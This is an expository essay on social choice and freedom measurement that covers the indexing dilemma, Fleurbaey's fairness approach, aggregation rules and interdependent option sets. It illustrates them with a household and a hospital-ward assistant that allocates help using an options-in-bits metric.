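Both methods respect dominance, the principle that whoever has more in every dimension is better placed, although the deprivation count sometimes scores two such people as equal. Sen thought we could rely on dominance without waiting for people to agree on how much each dimension matters. Allan Gibbard showed in 1979 that dominance can contradict a second principle that also seems reasonable, which is to respect a person's own priorities when comparing two situations that person could be in. Economists call this problem the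 indexing dilemma.

Suppose we describe people's situations with two numbers, one for mobility and one for quiet. Ada prefers (4, 1) to (2, 4), because she would give up a lot of quiet to get about more easily. Cleo prefers (1, 3) to (5, 2), because quiet matters more to her. The two principles then imply the following:

1. Ada at (2, 4) is better placed than Cleo at (1, 3), because she has more of both.
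2. Cleo at (1, 3) is better placed than Cleo at (5, 2), by her own priorities.
3. Cleo at (5, 2) is better placed than Ada at (4, 1), because she has more of both.
4. Ada at (4, 1) is better placed than Ada at (2, 4), by her own priorities.

The ranking is now circular, because it implies that Ada at (2, 4) is better placed than Ada at (2, 4). An assistant that used such a ranking to help whoever was worse placed could get contradictory instructions.

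Fleurbaey proves that almost any disagreement, not just the one in this example, produces a cycle if the dimensions are continuous. Suppose Ada prefers situation a to situation b, and Cleo prefers b to a. Suppose both situations then improve slightly in every dimension. If the improvements are small enough, Ada still prefers the old a to the new b, and Cleo still prefers the old b to the new a. The same four steps then produce a cycle. Respecting everyone's priorities and applying dominance everywhere is therefore possible only if everyone ranks all situations in the same way.

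Switching from outcomes to options produces the same cycle. Let (2, 4) stand for an option set in which Ada can have any level of mobility up to 2 together with any level of quiet up to 4. Since she prefers more of both, she would choose the highest levels, so she ranks the sets as she ranked the pairs. Fleurbaey proves a general version for option sets, in which each person ranks a set by its best option.

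The British survey's estimates also produce a cycle if dominance also covers people who have more of one thing and no less of anything else. Suppose Ada has the attachment group's priorities and Cleo has the stability group's. A sociable life has attachment at level 3 and autonomy at level 1, and an independent life has attachment at level 1 and autonomy at level 4. Both lives have everything else at level 3. By the estimates for their groups, Ada prefers the sociable life even if the independent one comes with full enjoyment, while Cleo prefers the independent life even if the sociable one does. Adding full enjoyment can therefore replace the slight improvement in the earlier four-step argument, and the same cycle follows.

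The published ICECAP weights avoid the cycle by scoring the sociable life with full enjoyment 0.058 higher than the independent life, although Cleo and others with her priorities would choose the independent one.

### One reversal is enough

In 2007, Pattanaik and Xu showed that the problem arises even without fully respecting people's priorities. They assumed only that at least one pair of situations ranks one way for one person and the opposite way for another, which they call minimal relativism. The difference could come from the two people's values or from the customs of their societies. No transitive ranking of people's living standards can satisfy both minimal relativism and dominance along with continuity, the requirement that a strict ranking survive a small enough change in what someone has.

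*On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) extends the result beyond living standards. In one example, a man compares cars by price, durability and fuel consumption. If one car is better on some of these and worse on others, he lets his wife's taste in colours decide. His preferences can't be both transitive and continuous. Ward staff could run into the same problem if they compared patients on mobility and speech, and considered whether a patient lives alone only when one patient had better mobility and the other had better speech.

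Continuity is the most technical condition, and it may not hold on a questionnaire with only a few levels. If the levels don't allow for a slight improvement, some disagreements are harmless. But the cycle in the British survey arose with four levels, so having few levels doesn't always prevent the problem.

Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, prove a similar result for freedom itself. If a way of comparing people's freedom takes even moderate account of differences in their values, it conflicts with some compelling criteria for deciding who is freer. So the difficulty doesn't arise only because we judge an option set by what a person would choose from it.

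### Giving up one of the principles

A designer can keep dominance and ignore personal priorities when comparing people, as ICECAP and the Alkire–Foster method do. Heitzig and Potham's power metric also ignores these priorities. Fleurbaey calls such an index perfectionist, because it judges everyone's life by a standard that doesn't depend on their own preferences.

Using one scale for everyone seems easier to accept for options than for outcomes. Fleurbaey mentions an idea associated with the Chicago school of economics, that two people who choose from the same set are equally well off, whatever they prefer. If Ada and Cleo have the same options, Cleo can hardly complain that someone has forced Ada's tastes on her. Fleurbaey agrees that a badly chosen option set does less harm than a badly chosen outcome, because it leaves people some choice. But he asks why they should have no say in which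 options they get. If Cleo wanted a quiet room and an assistant gives her ten new places to go, she has more options but isn't much better off.

The alternative is to keep personal priorities and give up dominance. Fleurbaey argues that having more of everything isn't decisive when people want different things. Cleo at (5, 2) has more mobility and more quiet than Ada at (4, 1), but she is far from her ideal mix. She would gladly move to (1, 3), which Ada would consider much worse than her own (4, 1). If Fleurbaey is right, the comparison between them is doubtful even though Cleo has more of both. But without dominance, the designer has no basis for comparing Ada and Cleo, so something has to replace it.

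Sen proposed leaving difficult comparisons unranked. His intersection approach ranks two situations only when every reasonable set of weights gives the same result. Brun and Tungodden examined in 2004 whether this solves the dilemma. Leaving pairs unranked doesn't solve it by itself, because each of the four steps in the cycle follows directly from one of the two principles, without assuming that every pair has a ranking. The designer still has to withdraw one of the steps, for example by refusing to rank Cleo's own two situations because Ada would rank them differently, which seems an odd reason to disregard Cleo's view of her own life.

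In their 2024 book, Pattanaik and Xu consider weakening dominance instead, so that it applies only when one person is very well off and the other is very badly off. This weaker principle is compatible with respect for people's own values. It would let an assistant conclude that a patient who can walk, talk and go home tomorrow has more freedom than one who can't leave her bed or speak. It probably wouldn't rank two patients with different moderate disabilities, though an assistant often has to choose between people like them.

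Strict dominance rarely settles such cases either. With five unrelated dimensions and no ties, the chance that one of two people is ahead in all of them is only 1 in 16. In real lives the dimensions are usually somewhat positively correlated, so the chance is probably higher.

### Fleurbaey's fairness approach

Fleurbaey's own solution compares everyone with a common reference, using each person's priorities. It works as follows:

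1. Choose a reference mix of the dimensions, such as equal amounts of mobility and quiet.
2. Imagine a path of situations that all have this mix, from very little of both to a great deal of both.
3. For each person, find the point on the path that they consider exactly as good as their actual situation.
4. Rank people by how far along the path their points are.

Suppose Ada values a step of mobility four times as much as a step of quiet, and Cleo values a step of quiet nine times as much as a step of mobility. These priorities fit the choices that led to the cycle. By her own weights, Ada has 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 units at (4, 1). A point (r, r) on the path gives her 5r units, so her position is r = 17/5 = 3.4. Cleo's position at (1, 3) is (1 + 9 × 3)/10 = 2.8. Each calculation uses only that person's weights, and multiplying all of Ada's weights by ten would leave her position unchanged.

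The table shows the positions for this path and for two others whose reference mixes contain twice as much of one thing as of the other.

| | Equal amounts (1, 1) | More mobility (2, 1) | More quiet (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada at (4, 1) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Cleo at (1, 3) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ada at (2, 4) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Cleo at (5, 2) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Each of the three paths gives a ranking that has no cycles and respects Ada's and Cleo's own priorities. On the equal-amounts path, Ada at (2, 4) ranks below Cleo at (1, 3), although Ada has more of both. Dominance now applies only to situations on the path, where, for example, (3, 3) is better than (2, 2) for everyone. Fleurbaey shows that this is about as much of dominance as we can keep while respecting everyone's priorities.

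Fleurbaey proves that an index must depend only on how people order situations if it respects personal priorities, applies dominance along such a path and makes no sudden jumps, provided everyone can match any situation to a point on the path. The approach therefore can't use a measure of how satisfied Ada is. It does use information about other situations, because we have to know which point on the path she would accept in exchange for her own situation. Arrow's independence condition excludes this information.

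The choice of path still affects who gets help. In every situation in the table, Cleo ranks above Ada if the reference mix contains more mobility, and Ada ranks above Cleo if it contains more quiet. Cleo cares little about mobility, so she would have to go far along a mobility-heavy path to reach a point she values as much as what she has now. An assistant that helps the lower-ranked person would therefore help Ada in the first case and Cleo in the second, without any change in either woman's life or priorities.

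Fleurbaey doesn't think the reference has to be arbitrary. Suppose several people have an equal right to some resources. If one of them would prefer an equal share to her present situation, and another prefers his present situation to an equal share, she has arguably been treated less well than he has. On a ward, an equal share might be twenty minutes a day of the robot's time. This is easier to specify than an equal share of mobility, which nobody can hand out. But twenty minutes helps some patients much more than others, which was Sen's original objection to comparing people by their resources.

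The positions also allow only comparisons of levels. Fleurbaey's argument does not imply that moving from 2 to 3 on the path is as large a gain for Ada as for Cleo, so an assistant would need a further reason to add their gains together.

This approach would also bring back the need to learn people's priorities, which Heitzig and Potham designed their assistant to avoid. Ben could get more help by claiming to want something the reference mix contains plenty of, because that would lower his position. A patient who struggles with a question about dignity would find it even harder to say how much mobility and quiet would be exactly as good as her present life, so a nurse would probably have to guess.

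## Sum, product, maximin and leximin

Even with everyone's options on one scale, an assistant needs an aggregation rule to turn three people's numbers into one choice. In the household, the best-known rules lead to different choices. Ada, Ben and Cleo can attain 4, 16 and 4 goals under plan A; 2, 64 and 4 under plan B; and 2, 16 and 32 under plan C.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
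| Sum of goals | 24 | 70 | 50 | B |
| Sum of bits | 8 | 9 | 10 | C |
| Product of goals | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | C |
| Fewest bits anyone has | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |

Adding up goals favours Ben, who already has the most, and adding up bits favours Cleo. Maximin picks plan A, the only plan that helps Ada, who has the least. It leaves plans B and C tied, because the worst-off person has 1 bit under both. Leximin also picks plan A, but it ranks C above B because the second worst-off person has 4 bits under C and only 2 under B.

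Each rule relies on a different comparison between people, so one way to choose a rule is to ask which comparisons the designers could defend.

### What each rule compares

In the 1970s, economists worked out which comparisons lead to which rule. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) starts from three conditions that the sum rule and leximin both meet. Two of them, independence and the Pareto principle, also appear in Arrow's theorem. The third, anonymity, means that swapping Ada's numbers with Ben's changes nothing. If the planner can compare people's gains but not their levels, only the sum rule meets all three.

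The proof, which goes back to the mathematician John Milnor, works by showing that plans with equal totals must tie. Suppose the assistant could do A and B together, leaving Ada, Ben and Cleo with 2, 6 and 2 bits, for a total of 10. Plan C leaves them with 1, 4 and 5, which is also 10.

1. Names don't matter, so we can sort each list from lowest to highest. This gives 2, 2, 6 and 1, 4, 5.
2. Levels aren't comparable, so the zero on each person's scale is arbitrary, and we can subtract the same amount from both numbers in any position. Subtracting the smaller number each time leaves 1, 0, 1 and 0, 2, 0.
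3. Sorting again gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 2. Subtracting again leaves 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1.
4. Sorting once more makes the lists identical, so the plans tie.

If one plan has a larger total than another, we can take the surplus away from everyone in equal shares to make the two plans tie. Restoring the surplus makes everyone better off, so the plan with the larger total must rank higher.

If the planner can compare levels but not gains, the result is leximin, provided two further conditions hold. People whom the choice doesn't affect must not influence it, and the rule must not be leximin's mirror image, which always favors the best-off. The sum rule also meets both conditions.

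Suppose Ada has fewer options than Ben under both of two plans, and she gains from a switch while he loses. If the scale gives only the order of their levels, not the size of the differences, then a gain of one goal for Ada and a loss of fifty for Ben is equivalent to a gain of fifty and a loss of one. The rule must therefore treat all such conflicts alike and always favor either the worse-off person or the better-off person.

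A planner who always sides with the worse-off person in conflicts between two people is committed to leximin for a whole ward. D'Aspremont and Gevers take this result from the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose a plan raises Ada from 1 bit to 2 but lowers Ben from 6 to 4 and Cleo from 5 to 3. We can split the plan into two changes, one where Ada gains half a bit at Ben's expense and one where she gains half a bit at Cleo's. The planner favors each change because Ada is worse off than the person who loses, so by transitivity the planner favors the whole plan. The same argument works for more people, with more steps.

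*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews these results and describes what follows from fewer conditions. If the only conditions are anonymity and the use of level comparisons, a rule must judge every plan by the person at some fixed position in the order, such as the worst-off or the one in the middle. Judging plans by the median grade on a ward is one such rule. If we add the mild requirement that people with less get at least as much weight as people with more, the fixed position must be that of the worst-off.

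The product rule relies on ratios. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied utility numbers that let us say Ada's utility has doubled but don't let us compare one unit of hers with one unit of Ben's. Multiplying all of Ada's numbers by ten must therefore leave the ranking of plans unchanged. If everyone's numbers are positive and the ranking has no sudden jumps, the only rules that always favor a plan that is better for everyone are products, possibly with a different exponent for each person. Anonymity, which requires treating everyone alike, makes the exponents equal.

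The product rule never uses the fact that Ben has eight times as many options as Ada, so it doesn't require ratios between people. Those ratios would need what Nebel (2024) describes as the strongest kind of scale on which welfare could plausibly be measured.

| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Changes that don't affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Units | Adding a constant to one person's numbers |
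| Product | Neither levels nor units, but all numbers must be positive and have a meaningful zero | Multiplying one person's numbers by a constant |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels | Any change to everyone's scale that preserves order |

The product rule needs a zero that means the same for everyone. In a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out that ratio scales keep this one piece of information comparable between people. A common zero is easier to define for options than for happiness, because a person with zero options can't attain anything on the list, whoever they are.

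The product also fails to distinguish between plans if a patient can't attain any goal under any of them, because every product is then zero, whatever the assistant does for anyone else. Weymark and Tsui prove that if scores can be zero, no continuous rule that uses only ratios can rank a plan higher whenever it helps someone and hurts nobody. If scores can also be negative, the only such rules that rank a plan higher whenever it helps everyone let one person decide everything.

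The assistant should multiply counts, not bits. Heitzig and Potham's metric can be negative in bits, so two patients with −2 bits each would have the same product as two patients with 2 bits each. Counts avoid this because −2 bits corresponds to a quarter of a goal that is certain to be achieved, which is still positive.

Multiplying people's gains over doing nothing, as in bargaining theory, would not help choose between plans A, B and C. Each plan leaves two people with no gain, so all three would score zero.

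Some wards may have no common scale. Staff might be able to grade patients with mobility problems against one another, and likewise patients with speech problems, but be unable to compare grades between the two groups. According to *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales*, if nothing links the groups' scales, one group alone determines the whole ranking of options. This is a serious difficulty for Gotoh and Yoshihara's suggestion that people can be compared only within their own type of disadvantage.

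### Splitting each of Ada's options into sixteen

Adding bits gives the same ranking as multiplying counts, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Under plan A, for example, the product of the counts is 4 × 16 × 4 = 256, or 2 to the power of 8, and the bits add up to 8. D'Aspremont and Gevers use this fact to derive the theorem about products from the one about sums. Multiplying one person's counts by a constant adds a constant to their bits, which doesn't change the ranking under the sum rule.

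This protects the sum of bits from one kind of arbitrary choice in how options are listed. Suppose the designers install a radio with sixteen stations in Ada's part of the house, and their software lists everything she can do sixteen times, once for each station. She now has 32 goals instead of 2, and plan A would give her 64 instead of 4. The lists for Ben and Cleo don't change.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
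|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of goals | 84 | 100 | 80 | B |
| Sum of bits | 12 | 13 | 14 | C |
| Fewest bits anyone has | 2 | 2 | 4 | C |

The sum of bits still picks plan C because Ada has 4 more bits under every plan, which leaves the differences between the totals the same. Maximin switches from A to C because it compares Ada's bits with other people's. She used to have the fewest, but now she has 5 and Cleo has only 2, so Cleo is now the person to help. The sum of goals still picks plan B, but A now ranks above C and would win with thirty-two stations.

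If choosing a radio station matters to Ada, she has more options than the old list showed, and a rule that prioritizes the worst-off should take this into account. If she never listens to the radio, maximin gives the wrong result, because the assistant has stopped helping her after a change in its software. The sum of bits avoids this question only because it doesn't depend on who has less, which is also what people dislike about it.

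The protection fails if the splitting is uneven. Suppose Ada can now reach the bathroom and the balcony, and plan A would add the kitchen and the garden. If the designers split only the kitchen and the garden, into sixteen versions each, plan A takes her from 2 goals to 34, a gain of 4.1 bits. Plan A's total is then 11.1 bits, which beats plan C's 10. Eight versions of each would also be enough for plan A to win. If the designers instead split only the bathroom and the balcony into sixteen versions each, plan A takes her from 32 goals to 34. Her gain shrinks to 0.09 bits, so the plan appears to do almost nothing for her.

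Splitting seems more likely to be uneven in practice. The assistant's model will probably represent a kitchen full of sensors and connected appliances in more detail than a garden with a bench. The sum of bits would then favour whoever could gain access to the kitchen.

### Whether a doubling counts the same for everyone

The designers wanted to choose between Ada, Ben and Cleo without comparing them, and the product rule only appears to do this. When it picks plan C over plan B, it counts Cleo's three doublings as more than Ben's two. Without anonymity, the theorem about ratios also allows a rule that counts a doubling for Ada four times as much as one for anyone else, and plan A would then win.

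Anonymity rules out favouritism. Applied to these numbers, it also implies that doubling one person's options is worth as much as doubling another's, which is a comparison of units between people.

The assumption is easier to see when the time horizon changes for only one person. Suppose the designers count what Ben and Cleo can do in one day but what Ada can do over four days, with a separate choice each day. Her 2 goals become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences, and the 4 goals under plan A become 256. Each doubling of her daily options now counts as four doublings, so plan A wins with 14 bits to plan C's 13. Multiplying all of Ada's counts by a constant would not change the product rule's ranking, but raising them to the fourth power can. To defend the original answer, the designers have to argue that one day of Ada's choices deserves the same weight as one day of Cleo's.

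*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) considers the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare. It concludes that the claim is false if read narrowly, but that current theory lends support to a broader version. The sum of bits fits the broader version well, because it compares people's gains without using any information about welfare.

The logarithm also determines how much priority people with few options receive. An extra goal for Ada, taking her from 2 to 3, adds as many bits as eight extra goals for Ben, taking him from 16 to 24. D'Aspremont and Gevers make the general point that how much weight a utilitarian sum gives to inequality depends on how quickly each person's scale flattens out. A designer who chooses the logarithm is therefore also taking a position on inequality.

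Another way to avoid a common unit is to rescale each person's numbers so that their worst available plan scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then add the scores. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. In the household, Ada's single doubling now counts as much as Cleo's three doublings, and the three plans tie because each is the best for one person and the worst for the other two.

The tie breaks if somebody thinks of a new plan that would give Ada 8 goals. Plan A then scores only half a point and falls behind B and C, although the original three plans have not changed. Arrow similarly objected that, under relative utilitarianism, adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first.

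### Patients who gain little from help

Maximin avoids weighing gains against losses by giving absolute priority to the worst-off. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, objected that it would apparently require society to provide medical procedures that might keep people "barely alive but with little satisfaction", even if the cost reduced everyone else to poverty.

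The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a ward. Suppose the worst-off of twenty patients can attain one goal for sure, which is 0 bits. The robot could spend its whole day making his call button slightly more reliable and moving a few things within his reach, for a gain of 0.1 bits, or it could give each of the other nineteen patients an extra bit, doubling their options. Under maximin, the robot helps the worst-off patient, even though helping the others would add 19 bits in total.

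Rawls considered this kind of case and thought it would not arise in practice. He assumed that society is close-knit, so that improving the prospects of the better-off also improves those of the worst-off. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can easily cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and the sum rule would not differ in practice, because everyone's satisfaction would rise together.

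Rawls's assumption is even harder to defend on a ward, where an hour the robot spends with one patient rarely helps the patient in the next bed. But Arrow also noted that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for individual decisions about who gets what. A hospital could follow Rawls in deciding how to fund care without programming a robot to use maximin.

Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) illustrates the objection with a medical example. Two patients have severe pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that Rawls's principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, because that patient is less fortunate, even though it would do "much more good" for the otherwise healthy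 one.

Harsanyi's objection applies mainly to an assistant that decides who is worst off before considering what each decision would do. Suppose the assistant instead compares the options people would have after each decision. If whoever goes untreated dies, the worst-off person has no options either way, so the two decisions tie under maximin. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the options of the treated patient, who can do far more with the drug if he is the one without cancer.

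Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. On this view, passing over a patient because others would benefit more uses him as a means to their benefit. Harsanyi replied that withholding a resource from someone with no prior right to it isn't using him. If it were, he argued, sacrificing the healthy patient's great need for the other's small one would be a worse violation. Harsanyi seems right about the antibiotic, though a patient whom the robot passed over every day might reasonably feel that he didn't count.

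Some patients can't gain anything. Arrow pointed out that someone whose physical or psychological limits prevent much enjoyment may be the worst-off, and may therefore determine policy for everyone while gaining little from it. Suppose a fourth member of the household is unconscious and has 0 bits whatever the assistant does. The lowest number is then 0 under all three plans, so maximin can't choose among them. Leximin moves on to the next person, Ada, and picks plan A.

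But under leximin, other people's options affect the choice only if the plans are exactly equal for the worst-off person. If one plan would give the unconscious patient an extra hundredth of a bit, everyone else's options again don't count. The error in any estimate of someone's options is likely to be larger than that, so an assistant using leximin could spend its whole day on a difference that doesn't exist.

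### Thresholds and priority weights

A threshold gives priority only to people who have too little. The designers set a minimum number of bits for each person, and the assistant looks for the plan with the smallest total shortfall below that minimum. If several plans tie, it chooses the one with the largest sum of bits.

The height of the threshold can change which plan wins. If the minimum is 2 bits, only Ada falls short, and plan A wins because it brings her up to the minimum. If the minimum is 5 bits, Ada is 4 bits short, Ben 1 and Cleo 3. Plans A and B each reduce the total shortfall by 1 bit and plan C reduces it by 3, so C wins. Thresholds also rely on comparisons of levels, so splitting Ada's options into sixteen puts her above the 2-bit minimum without helping her.

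This rule answers Arrow's objection only in some cases. If several of the other nineteen patients are below the minimum, their larger gains will usually outweigh the 0.1 bits. But if all nineteen are above it, the robot must still spend its day on the call button, because the rule puts any reduction in shortfall before any gain above the minimum.

A different threshold rule counts how many people reach the minimum and ignores how far below it the rest are. The robot would then help the nineteen, since the call button doesn't bring the worst-off patient up to the minimum. But it would never have a reason to help him, except to break ties. Like the simple poverty count, this rule would also favour people just below the minimum.

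Priority weights give people with less a larger say, but not an absolute one. One version ranks people by how much they have and multiplies each person's bits by a weight for their rank. With weights of 3 for the worst-off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best-off, plans A, B and C score 14, 13 and 16, so C wins. If the weight for the worst-off is raised to 6, the scores are 20, 16 and 19, and A wins.

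On the ward, the worst-off patient's 0.1 bits would outweigh an extra bit for each of the others only if his weight were more than 190 times theirs. Designers can therefore use weights to address Arrow's objection directly, by setting how large a loss to others is too much. But they have to compare both levels, to put people in order, and units, to trade one person's bits for another's.

Even with both comparisons, a rule can't give more weight to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts gives an example with two people. If a rule treats 10 each as exactly as good as 8 and 14, it must also treat 10 each as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. Measured from 10 each, every pair has the same loss and gain multiplied by a constant, and without a meaningful zero, the rule can't distinguish a large gap from a small one.

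Measurements in bits have a zero, where a person has a single certain option, so a rule could give more weight to people the closer they are to it. Arrow showed that maximin is the limiting case of a family of rules as aversion to risk increases, and Heitzig and Potham's objective also has an adjustable parameter for inequality.

### Making option sets more equal

All these rules start by turning each person's option set into a number. In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (working paper 1995, published 1998), Ok and Kranich asked when one distribution of option sets is more equal than another. They started from the standard idea that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces income inequality, as long as the two don't change places.

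Unlike with money, one person can often gain an option without another losing it. In Ok and Kranich's version of an equalizing transfer, the person with fewer options receives one that the other already has, and the other keeps it. If Ben can reach the garden and Ada can't, helping Ada reach it makes the household more equal. If two people have the same number of options but not the same ones, each receives one of the other's.

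They developed the theory for two people who both rank option sets by the number of options. One distribution is more equal than another if a series of such steps turns the second into the first. Every welfare measure that is averse to inequality in their sense then gives the same ranking. This result is the counterpart of a well-known theorem about income.

Ok and Kranich's method can leave two arrangements unranked even when one gives people more equal numbers of options. Suppose Ada can reach only the balcony, while Ben can reach the balcony, the kitchen and the garden. In a second arrangement, Ada can reach the balcony and the kitchen, and Ben can reach the kitchen and the garden. The numbers have gone from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2, but the method doesn't rank the arrangements because Ben has lost the balcony, and no series of permitted steps takes an option away from anyone. The method also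 leaves arrangements unranked if the two people's combined options differ, so it can't compare plan B with doing nothing if plan B gives Ben something that neither he nor Ada had before.

Using even a little information about preferences can block every step. Suppose Ada and Ben both rank sets of options by size, break ties by the best option in each set, and like the balcony best. Ada has only the balcony, and Ben has the kitchen and the garden. If Ada were also given the kitchen, they would have two options each, but hers would include the balcony, so she would overtake him. The rule against changing places forbids this, so they can never reach the arrangement in which both have all three options. Ok and Kranich call this "very troubling".

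Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester (2011), in *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies*, report a later theorem by Ok that generalizes the difficulty. Counting is the only complete ranking of individual option sets that is compatible with the transfer principle and some other basic properties of equality. A designer who wants to use transfers must therefore either accept counting, which its discoverers called naive, or leave some people's option sets unranked.

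For three people, Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester describe a family of rules that add up the number of options each person has, weighted by how the three sets rank in size. The smallest set has a weight of 1, and the larger sets can have lower or negative weights. If both larger sets have a weight of zero, the rule is maximin. If the middle set has a weight of zero and the largest a weight of −1, the score is the smallest number of options minus the largest, which measures only equality.

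In the household, doing nothing scores 2 − 16 = −14 on the equality rule. Plan A scores −12, plan C −30 and plan B −62. An assistant that aimed only for equality would therefore rank doing nothing above helping Cleo or Ben, although neither plan would take an option away from anyone else. This seems a strong reason to treat equality as one aim among several.

A second family of rules counts how many people share each option, which avoids having to decide who has the larger set. These rules give the most weight to options that everyone has, followed by those that two of the three have. Making the garden accessible to Ada would count for more if Ben and Cleo could already use it. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester also propose rules that use percentages instead of totals, so the same change can be good in one household and bad in another. For example, adding an option for only one person may matter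 less where everyone already has many.

In *Freedom justice* (Kolm, 2009), equal freedom is the central principle of justice. If equal freedom is impossible or would be inefficient, Kolm turns to second-best principles, including "freedom maximins", which give priority to whoever has the least freedom. An assistant following a freedom maximin could widen Cleo's options without first making everyone equally free, but it would have to judge who is least free. It would also have to know whether the options it gives one person are still available to the others, since Ada and Ben can use the garden at the same time but not the only bathroom.

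## Options that depend on what other people do

Ada, Ben and Cleo share one car, and each of them can take it for the day if neither of the others does. A separate list of each person's options has two entries, driving and staying at home, so each person has 1 bit and the total is 3 bits. But the household can reach only four outcomes, or 2 bits: Ada drives, Ben drives, Cleo drives, or nobody does. If each of them had a car, they could reach eight outcomes, or 3 bits, so the separate lists give the same total for one car as for three.

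This mistake can change what an assistant does. Suppose it can either keep the car in working order or repair two bicycles, one for Ada and one for Ben. The car scores 3 bits and the bicycles 2 if we add up the separate lists, but both plans score 2 bits if we count the outcomes the household can reach.

### Ten people and one exit

The car is a domestic version of an example by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, which Schmidt discusses at length in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* Ten people are in a locked room with a single key. Anyone can pick up the key and leave, but the door then shuts for good on the other nine. Nobody leaves. Cohen argued that each prisoner is free to leave, but collectively they are not. He was thinking of workers under capitalism, each of whom might be able to rise out of their class, although they could not all do so.

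Schmidt compares Cohen's room with one whose door stays open, so that all ten prisoners could walk out one after another. If each prisoner's options are counted separately, each has 1 bit in either room, for a total of 10 bits. Jointly, the prisoners can reach eleven outcomes in Cohen's room (3.46 bits) and 1,024 in the room with the open door (10 bits).

One response is to count an option only if everyone could use it at once. By that rule, nobody in the household has the car as an option, and buying it added nothing to their options. The philosopher John Gray objected that a telephone network can't carry every subscriber's call at once, yet we don't usually conclude that this makes its subscribers unfree.

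Schmidt's own answer is that Cohen's prisoners are unfree because they are in one another's power. Any one of them could take away almost all of the others' options, and the others could neither undo this nor hold that person accountable. A telephone subscriber is hardly in anyone's power, because many people would have to act together to block a call. On this view, it matters who could take an option away, whether or not they ever do. Ben depends on Ada's goodwill for the car even if she always leaves it for him.

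Schmidt still wants to measure freedom person by person, partly because everyone belongs to many groups and it is unclear which groups' joint freedom should count. The designers of a ward assistant would have to decide whether to count the joint options of the patients in one room, of all the patients, or of patients and nurses together.

### Why a person's option set is hard to define

The economist Kaushik Basu pointed out in 1987 that capability sets are interdependent, because what one person can achieve depends on what others choose. Sen's formula for capability starts from X, the set of all bundles of goods within a person's reach, and treats that set as fixed. But Ada's X includes the car only on days when Ben and Cleo don't take it.

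Other people can also affect what goods do for their owner. In *Functionings and Capabilities*, Basu and López-Calva (2002) quote Adam Smith's remark that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a respectable day-labourer in the Europe of Smith's time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Whether someone can go out without shame therefore depends partly on what other people wear.

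*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) explains that measures of freedom need a set from which a person can freely choose, and that no such set is clearly defined when each person's choice can change what is available to the others. Pattanaik raised this problem in *Some Non-welfaristic Issues in Welfare Economics* (1994). It appears even in a simple exchange economy. If Ada wants to swap eggs for some of Ben's bread, we can't list the amounts of bread she could have until we know how many eggs he would want for it.

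Holding the others' choices fixed doesn't solve this. Ada has two options if Ben and Cleo stay at home and one if Ben has taken the car, but neither set of options describes her position before anyone has decided.

### Judging the whole game form

A game form specifies what each person can choose and which outcome follows from everyone's choices, but not what anyone prefers. Economists had already used game forms to describe rights, and *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets 2006) proposed ranking them by how much freedom they give a person. In one of its examples, a man walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but he might now get shot. In another, a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too. Their patients are better off, although only the doctors gained new options.

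The game form for the car needs a rule for mornings when several people want it. Suppose everyone tells the assistant by seven o'clock whether they want the car. Ada has first claim, then Ben, then Cleo.

Bervoets studied two criteria, both of which use the person's own preferences:

Max = the best outcome that any combination of everyone's choices could give the person

MaxMin = the best outcome the person can guarantee, whatever the others choose

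MaxMin is about the worst that others could do to one person, whereas maximin is about the worst-off person in a group. If each member of the household would rather drive than stay at home, Max gives all three "driving", as if each had a car. MaxMin gives "driving" to Ada and "staying at home" to Ben and Cleo, as if those two had no car. It also treats Ben and Cleo alike, although Ben has to wait for only one person and Cleo for two.

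Max relies on the axiom that extra options for others never reduce a person's freedom, which the hunters example contradicts. MaxMin relies on the opposite axiom, which the doctors example contradicts. Bervoets acknowledges this weakness and also notes that each criterion's assessment of a whole game form is based on a single outcome. He finds MaxMin more acceptable.

*Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes* (Bervoets, 2007) introduced a third criterion, CardMin, which needs no preferences. For each choice open to a person, we count the outcomes that could follow, depending on what the others do. The person's score is the smallest of these counts, and a lower score means more control. If Ada claims the car, only one outcome can follow. If Ben claims it, either he or Ada will drive. If Cleo claims it, any of the three might drive, and three outcomes are also possible if she doesn't. Ada,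 Ben and Cleo therefore score 1, 2 and 3, which seems the right order.

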